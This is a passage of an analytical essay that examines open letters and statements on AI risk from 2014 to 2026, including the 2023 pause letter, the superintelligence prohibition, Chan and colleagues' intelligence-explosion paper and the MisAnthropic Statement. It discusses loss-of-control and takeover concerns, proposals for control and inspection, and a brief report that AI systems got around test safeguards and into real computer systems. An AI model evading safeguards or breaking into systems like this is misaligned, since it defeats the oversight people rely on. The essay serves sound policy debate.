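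These benefits do not make the dangers less likely, but they mean that delaying superintelligence would also do harm. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 30 million preventable deaths. About 8 billion people are alive today. Counting only them, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Nobody can estimate that chance so precisely. The calculation also exaggerates the harm from delay, because new treatments would still need trials and production, whereas some of the risks would begin as soon as the AI was running.

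## How do open letters use these arguments?

Open letters on AI first presented unpredictability as a reason for hope and later as a reason to stop. In 2015 the signatories could not predict how much good people would do with AI, and they asked for research. By 2023 signatories were asking for a pause, and their concern was that they could not predict what AI systems would do. In 2026 signatories began to name recursive self-improvement itself as the danger. Unpredictability is a good reason for research, but the case for a pause or a prohibition also needs arguments about how bad the results could be, whether anyone could undo them and what people would learn by waiting.

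### Two appeals for research

In a 2014 newspaper article, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek combined the explosion argument with the unpredictability claim. They complained that only a few non-profit institutes were seriously studying the risks, and made a modest request, that readers ask themselves what they could do to improve the odds.

The January 2015 letter, which asked for research, kept the article's sentence on magnified intelligence but left out the explosion. An attached paper listing research questions did mention an explosion. It quoted a panel of AI researchers, led by Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman in 2008 and 2009, who mostly doubted that an explosion would happen but still wanted research on how to avoid unexpected outcomes. Selman later signed the 2023 pause letter. Horvitz co-wrote the 2026 paper in which Chan and colleagues call preparing for an explosion an urgent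 priority.

The 2015 signatories included Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI research. The letter asked for research, which threatened nobody's projects. Days later Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, and by that summer the institute had divided about $7 million among 37 research projects. Musk might have given the money without the letter, since he had just attended the institute's conference in Puerto Rico that produced it.

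### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. They argued that companies were racing to build digital minds that no one could "understand, predict, or reliably control".

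The letter does not mention AI doing AI research. Its closest parallel to Good's argument is a question about whether to develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The unpredictability it describes comes from training, which produces "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". Models were only partly unpredictable at the time, since OpenAI had accurately forecast some of GPT-4's results. Prediction also matters less here than control, because harmful behavior would call for a pause even if it had been predicted exactly, whereas surprising but harmless behavior would not.

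The signatories wanted labs to use the pause to agree on safety rules that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They cite principles from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, as legal precedent in a footnote. But the principles are not binding law, and they require only that AI not pose an "unreasonable safety risk", which is a much lower standard. Another footnote lists technologies that society has paused, including human cloning and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. These are weak precedents for stopping an industry in which several of the world's richest companies were competing.

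By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, with Yoshua Bengio, Russell, Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak near the top of the list. Pranksters added false names at first, including that of China's president, Xi Jinping. LeCun, who had signed an open letter in 2015, said publicly that he disagreed with the premise of this one.

No leading developer announced a pause. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. But he also complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and OpenAI kept developing GPT-4. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. The US government obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading companies that month, and Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November. The letter may have hastened these government actions, but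 ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already alarmed many officials, and nobody can separate the letter's influence from the influence of those systems.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not mention prediction or an intelligence explosion, and it does not call for any particular action. That helps to explain why the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month and could now speak freely about the risks. In September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the statement to the European Parliament. This is clearer evidence of influence than exists for most open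 letters, though it shows only that one politician found the statement useful.

### A prohibition with two conditions

In September 2025, another group published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the opening of the United Nations General Assembly. They warned that AI could "soon far surpass human capabilities" and that people would find it increasingly hard to keep meaningful control. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports that they wanted an international agreement by the end of 2026. The more than 200 original signatories included ten Nobel Prize winners and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Governments can agree on a red line without forecasting what a superintelligence would do, because they only have to name the acts or abilities they will not accept.

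The Future of Life Institute went further a month later with its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The institute's announcement now carries a date in March 2026. Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that the signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

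Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, who wrote the 2014 article with the late Stephen Hawking, all support the statement. Eleven years after asking for more research, they were asking for a prohibition. Hinton and Bengio also signed, as did Prince Harry, the political broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

The statement does not mention prediction or recursive self-improvement. The actor Stephen Fry, who signed it, made a version of the unpredictability claim when he said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. This does not follow from the definition in the announcement, which is AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A system could fit that definition and still do what its developers intended. The prohibition is meant to give scientists time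 to find out whether anyone can build such a system.

The institute published a poll of Americans alongside the statement. Five percent of respondents supported the present unregulated development. Tegmark summed this up by saying that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but that 95 percent presumably includes people who had no opinion. A smaller share, 64 percent, supported the statement's first condition, that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

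The largest AI companies have continued to pursue superintelligence since then. The statement's clearest effect was to help bring together political groups that rarely cooperate. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) is about keeping people in charge of AI. Its endorsers include the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. A teachers' union can want people to stay in charge of AI without having any view on whether research effort has increasing returns, so the endorsements are evidence of political support but only weak evidence about whether an explosion is likely. After the US elections in November, the Future of Life Institute said that the "pro-human movement" was winning, but no one has shown that the declaration changed votes.

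### Recursive self-improvement by name

In July 2026, people inside the AI companies centred a public appeal on the explosion argument. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reports that more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that they "could be close to automating AI research" and that capability might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control" it. In this argument, AI becomes unpredictable because it may change faster than people can study it. The signatories do not claim that it is beyond human understanding in principle.

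Chan and colleagues' paper of September 2026 served a similar purpose in a different form. Its author list resembles an open letter's, with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Horvitz of Microsoft alongside Hinton, Bengio and the reinforcement-learning pioneer Andrew Barto. But the paper gives evidence for each step, lists reasons to doubt it and calls the conclusion uncertain, so readers can dispute the argument without having to consider who wrote it.

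Chan and colleagues make three groups of requests, the first of which is for information. They say current reporting rules either do not cover how companies use AI in their own research or do not specify what to measure. They want governments to consider standard reports and outside tests of AI systems before a company uses them internally. Inspectors might also work inside some companies, as they do at American nuclear plants.

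The second group would give governments ways to slow an explosion. Officials could limit how quickly capability may increase, develop the means to pause particular research jobs in a data centre, and require companies to test some automated researchers on computers with no outside connection. The paper also suggests war games and international agreements to reduce the risk that one country attacks another to stop its AI research. It warns that officials could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one.

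The third group of measures would help society adapt to an explosion that happens anyway. Governments would write emergency plans for sudden unemployment or a loss of control, pay for medical defences against biological attacks, and give citizens AI tools to detect unlawful uses of AI by the state. These measures would be useful even if AI progress stayed at its present pace, so they are easier to justify than limits on research.

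The same month, a group of government leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), available on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and governments for shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked members of the United Nations to explore a new institution that would set standards, make verification possible and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

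The leaders mention neither recursive self-improvement nor an intelligence explosion. They cite scientists and executives who warn that AI could develop faster than people can manage the risks, but they begin with past events in which AI systems got around test safeguards and into real computer systems. Those events justify testing and incident reports even without a forecast of superintelligence.

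The original 22 signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission; Finland's president and prime minister both signed. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The original list did not include the United States or China, where the leading developers are based.

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the call but wanted more. In *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), he asks governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have made it safe. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had made the same request two weeks earlier. Brakel also wants countries to invest in hardware that could verify an agreement between China and the United States.

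Teige's *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026) reports that governments and leading AI companies met in Paris on 9 November and pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. These pledges match much of what the leaders had requested in their call, but it is unclear whether the call led to them, since it welcomed initiatives that others had recently begun. The tone had also changed, with the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) opening with AI's promise as an unprecedented driver of progress. Two weeks later, the United Nations held a special summit on AI safety in Barbados. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that a Finnish minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the call, but she was hardly a neutral judge, since Finland's president had helped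 to launch the call.

### The statement against Anthropic

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, makes the most direct use of recursive self-improvement. It says Anthropic is racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, even though the company itself warns that this technology could "concentrate power and escape human control". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. The signatories ask the public to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power", but they do not ask for a pause or a ban.

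Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organised the statement, but CAIS's own *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says only that it "joined" the coalition. The statement's contact addresses belong to CAIS, which supports Constantin's account. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, reports that about 430 people had signed by the next evening.

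Supporters of the statement make stronger claims than it does. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Tegmark says that Anthropic warns of extinction in public while boasting to investors about recursive self-improvement as a competitive advantage. The institute also quotes a sentence about curbing Anthropic's political influence that does not appear in the published statement.

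Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, quotes a general defence from an Anthropic spokesperson, who said the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that careful development can succeed commercially. This answers the charge that a safety company should not compete at all, but not the charges about weakened pledges and lobbying. Amodei has separately defended the change to the pledges as necessary for flexibility. He largely shares his critics' premise. The Future of Life Institute quotes an essay from September in which he wrote that recursive self-improvement could advance faster than people's ability to control AI and "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

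The disagreement is therefore mostly about what a company should do if it believes the argument. Anthropic argues that others would build the technology anyway, so a careful company should be among the leaders. Nate Soares of MIRI, who signed the statement, responds in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He is unsure whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because you would do so more safely than others, but he argues that anyone who does must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that force the choice. By that standard, Anthropic's proposals for inspections and slower progress count in its favour, and any lobbying against safety laws counts against it.

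The share sale went ahead. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters that day and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. The company ended its first day of trading worth about $1.76 trillion. Its value later fell towards $1 trillion, but Nolan gives no evidence that the statement contributed to the fall.

### How the meaning of "unpredictable" changed

| Text | Main reason | Request |
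|---|---|---|
| Newspaper article, May 2014 | AI could be the best or the worst event in history | More work on the risks |
| Research letter, January 2015 | The benefits are too large to foresee | Research on reliable, beneficial AI |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No one can understand, predict or reliably control the systems | Six-month pause in training |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | AI might cause human extinction | Priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war |
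| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | No one knows how to control superintelligence | Prohibition with two conditions |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, March 2026 | People should stay in charge of AI | Shared principles |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | An explosion may come too fast for normal policymaking | Reporting, ways to slow research, emergency plans |
| Leaders' call, September 2026 | AI systems have already broken into real computer systems | Testing and possibly an international institution |
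| *The MisAnthropic Statement*, November 2026 | Anthropic is racing to build what it warns about | Rejection of its attempt to gain power |

These texts describe different things as hard to predict: what people would achieve (2015), how large trained models would behave (2023), and whether people could keep up with AI research done by AI (2026). Evidence that one of these is hard to predict is not evidence that the others are. For example, a model can have unexpected abilities while progress stays slow, and progress can become very fast while each model behaves much as its developers forecast.

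### From "we cannot predict" to a request

Unpredictability alone is not a reason to stop rather than continue, since unforeseen results include cures as well as disasters. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be worth 100 or −200, and nobody can undo it. Building it now is worth −50 on average, and never building it is worth 0. If researchers could first find out which case is true, and the delay reduced the benefit by a tenth, people could build it only in the good case, which would be worth 45 on average.

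The plan depends on three assumptions. If the research taught people nothing, they would face the same bad choice after the delay. If they could notice the harm quickly and undo it, so that the bad case meant a loss of only 5, then building at once would be worth 47.5 and waiting would be a mistake. And if the delay used up most of the benefit, waiting would gain little. So anyone arguing for delay has to explain how large the harm could be, why people could not reverse it and what they would learn in time.

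The 2015 request for research makes the weakest assumptions, which are that research can affect the results and is likely to be worth more than it costs. Complete unpredictability would undermine even this request, because researchers could learn nothing useful about systems whose behaviour followed no pattern.

To support a six-month pause, the signatories also had to assume that six months was long enough to agree on safety rules, that rivals would stop too, and that companies would not catch up afterwards. The last assumption is doubtful. If compute triples each year, it grows about 1.7-fold in six months. A company that kept buying chips during the pause could then start a training run as large as the one it would have started without the pause. It would have lost some experience with large models, but the pause would set it back by less than six months. A pause that also covered chip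 purchases would avoid this problem but cost much more.

A prohibition needs even stronger assumptions. Regulators must be able to recognise superintelligence before someone builds it, but abilities can be hard to forecast, so they would have to stop development well before that point and give up some safe and useful systems. The prohibition must also be able to end. If no one can predict anything about a superintelligence, scientists can never agree that one would be safe, and the first condition makes the prohibition permanent. Anyone who expects to lift it must take the more moderate view that people could learn to predict whether a superintelligence is safe, even if they could never predict its particular acts.

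The strictness of the prohibition depends on what "safely" means. Bengio says in Hardin's announcement that scientists must learn to design AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people". No useful technology meets that standard, including medicines. Russell describes the statement as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, and denies that it is a ban "in the usual sense". Regulators routinely impose that requirement on medicines and aircraft. The statement's text supports either reading, so two people could sign it and later disagree about whether its conditions had been met.

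Limits on recursive self-improvement are hard to define. Ord uses the term broadly enough to include AI that merely helps programmers, so a company obeying an immediate ban would have to go back to writing most of its code by hand. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute means only AI systems that improve themselves or build successors autonomously. But no sharp boundary separates the two when people hand over a little more work to AI each month. Chan and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by proposing limits on how fast capability rises, whether people or AI do the research, though regulators would then need a reliable measure of capability.

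Unpredictability supports requests for information better than any of these. If experts cannot tell whether automated research will lead to an intelligence explosion, that is a direct reason to collect data on it.

### Why people who disagree sign the same text

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked the first hundred or so signatories of the pause letter why they had signed it (*Why They're Worried*, 2023). Relatively few of those who answered were mainly worried that AI would soon threaten humanity. Many were more concerned that competition was pushing companies to release systems too quickly, and many doubted that a six-month pause would happen. They signed to start a public discussion or to make a warning heard.

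Those who answered may not be typical of the first hundred, let alone of the 27,565 people who had signed by May. Still, the study shows that a signature is poor evidence that someone believes every sentence. The range of views among the signatories also suggests this. Gary Marcus, who has long argued that language models are unreliable and will not lead to human-level AI without new methods, signed the pause letter, as did Soares, who fears that superintelligence would kill everyone. Yudkowsky, who shares that fear, refused to sign, writing in *TIME* that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

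An even wider group signed the statement against Anthropic. Soares and Marcus also signed it, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the ideas behind much work on AI safety. They can agree because the statement accuses Anthropic of inconsistency, and a person could accept that charge and conclude either that the company should stop building AI, if they believe its warnings, or that it should stop giving those warnings, if they don't.

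Such a coalition is therefore politically useful but weak as evidence. Dan Hendrycks of CAIS says that the coalition's members disagree about almost everything but recognise the danger of a company that thinks its own dominance is good for everyone. They can share that judgement about power without agreeing on whether superintelligence is near.

### Do the letters distract from present harms?

The best-known criticism of the pause letter came from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the letter's first reference, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). *Stochastic Parrots* discusses the harms of large language models and warns readers not to mistake fluent text for understanding. The four researchers responded to the letter within days. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as marking AI-generated content, but thought that talk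 of powerful digital minds drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing, including exploiting workers, using other people's data without consent and concentrating power in a few hands.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, raises a related objection in *Artificial Power* (2025). It argues that the promise of artificial general intelligence makes every other question about AI seem minor, which suits the companies that hope to build it. People who expect superintelligence to soon cure cancer or end the world may see complaints about wages, surveillance or electricity bills as petty.

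The pause letter does discuss some present harms. Its signatories asked about propaganda and lost jobs, and wanted companies to be liable for damage. But these points received far less attention than the proposed pause, so they do not answer a complaint about attention to present harms.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) provide better evidence in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They showed different kinds of news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people. People were generally more concerned about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, than about catastrophe. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This counts against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry to divide. But the critics were also concerned about legislators' limited time and research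 funders' limited money, which the experiment did not measure.

The harms AI causes now have also become harder to separate from those that more capable systems might cause. By September 2026 the leaders' call could cite real break-ins by AI systems as a reason to act on more capable ones. Requirements for testing and incident reports would help with both kinds of harm, whereas a prohibition on superintelligence would do little for someone who was wrongly refused a loan by a current system.

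### Do warnings flatter the companies?

A company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Gebru and her colleagues described this part of the pause letter as hype, and the criticism fits the extinction statement better, because heads of AI companies signed that statement. Some critics add that frightening politicians can help large companies get rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

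This explanation is hard to apply to Bengio, Hinton and the many other academics who signed without a company to promote. Signatories with a financial interest may also be sincere. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan. Companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk in a prospectus, so the warning proves little about what Anthropic's leaders believe, but it is not ordinary advertising either.

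Whether a warning benefits a company also doesn't show whether it is true. A tobacco company's claim that smoking is safe deserves suspicion because the company gains from it, but doctors can still test the claim. The same applies to an AI company's claim that its research may soon escape human control. METR's visit to Anthropic provided better evidence than another signature from the company's leaders would have, because outsiders examined the data.

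In 2026 the accusation of using safety for marketing came largely from people who believe the danger is real. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Adler thinks the company's warnings are true and objects that it acts as if they were advertising, whereas Gebru and her colleagues think the warnings are exaggerated.

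### What a long list of names can show

Open letters rely on readers' trust in the people who signed them. That trust is sometimes reasonable, because few readers can check the technical claims themselves. But a Nobel Prize in physics or a career in acting does not make someone an expert on recursive self-improvement, and even AI researchers have a poor record of predicting when AI will reach a given level of ability.

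The lists also leave out everyone who declined. If 1,300 developers sign a warning, they could be most of the people who saw it or a small minority. Surveys are more informative here because they also count people who don't share the concern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers surveyed, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Only about 15 percent of those invited took part, so this is not a precise measure of opinion either, but it shows that the concern is common among researchers and far from unanimous.

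Signatures are more informative when they go against the signatory's interests or earlier opinions. *Pacing the Frontier* is notable because its signatories work in the industry whose pace they want people to worry about. A list of signatories from different political camps is instead good evidence that a proposal might attract enough votes to become law.

### Could anyone carry out the demands?

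A pause or prohibition works only if every leading developer obeys it. A company that stopped alone would fall behind its rivals, and a country that stopped alone might fear the same. The 2023 signatories said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, but they did not explain how anyone would verify it.

Brakel's answer is to develop the means of verification first. Chips are physical objects, the largest training runs need enormous numbers of them, and inspectors could look for data centres as they look for nuclear facilities. Inspection is more promising for large training runs than for automated research. A company could run automated researchers on the chips it already uses to serve customers, and an inspector could not distinguish the two uses by counting chips. A forbidden project would also need less hardware as algorithms improve.

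Brakel reports that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed on-site safety inspectors. He welcomed this as a first step, but warned governments not to protect the companies from legal liability in return. Inspectors who understood how a company used AI in its research could see more than inspectors who only counted chips, if they were independent and could report what they found.

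Some supporters defend an unrealistic demand as a way to move the debate. Many signatories of the 2023 pause letter never expected a pause, and governments did begin to discuss advanced AI more seriously that year. But if people sign demands they do not expect anyone to meet, politicians have less reason to take the next demand literally, and a company can ignore it without seeming unreasonable. Narrower requests are easier to refuse openly and to check. For example, a government can see within a year whether companies have reported how much of their research AI does, while supporters and critics of the 2023 letter still disagree about whether it achieved anything.
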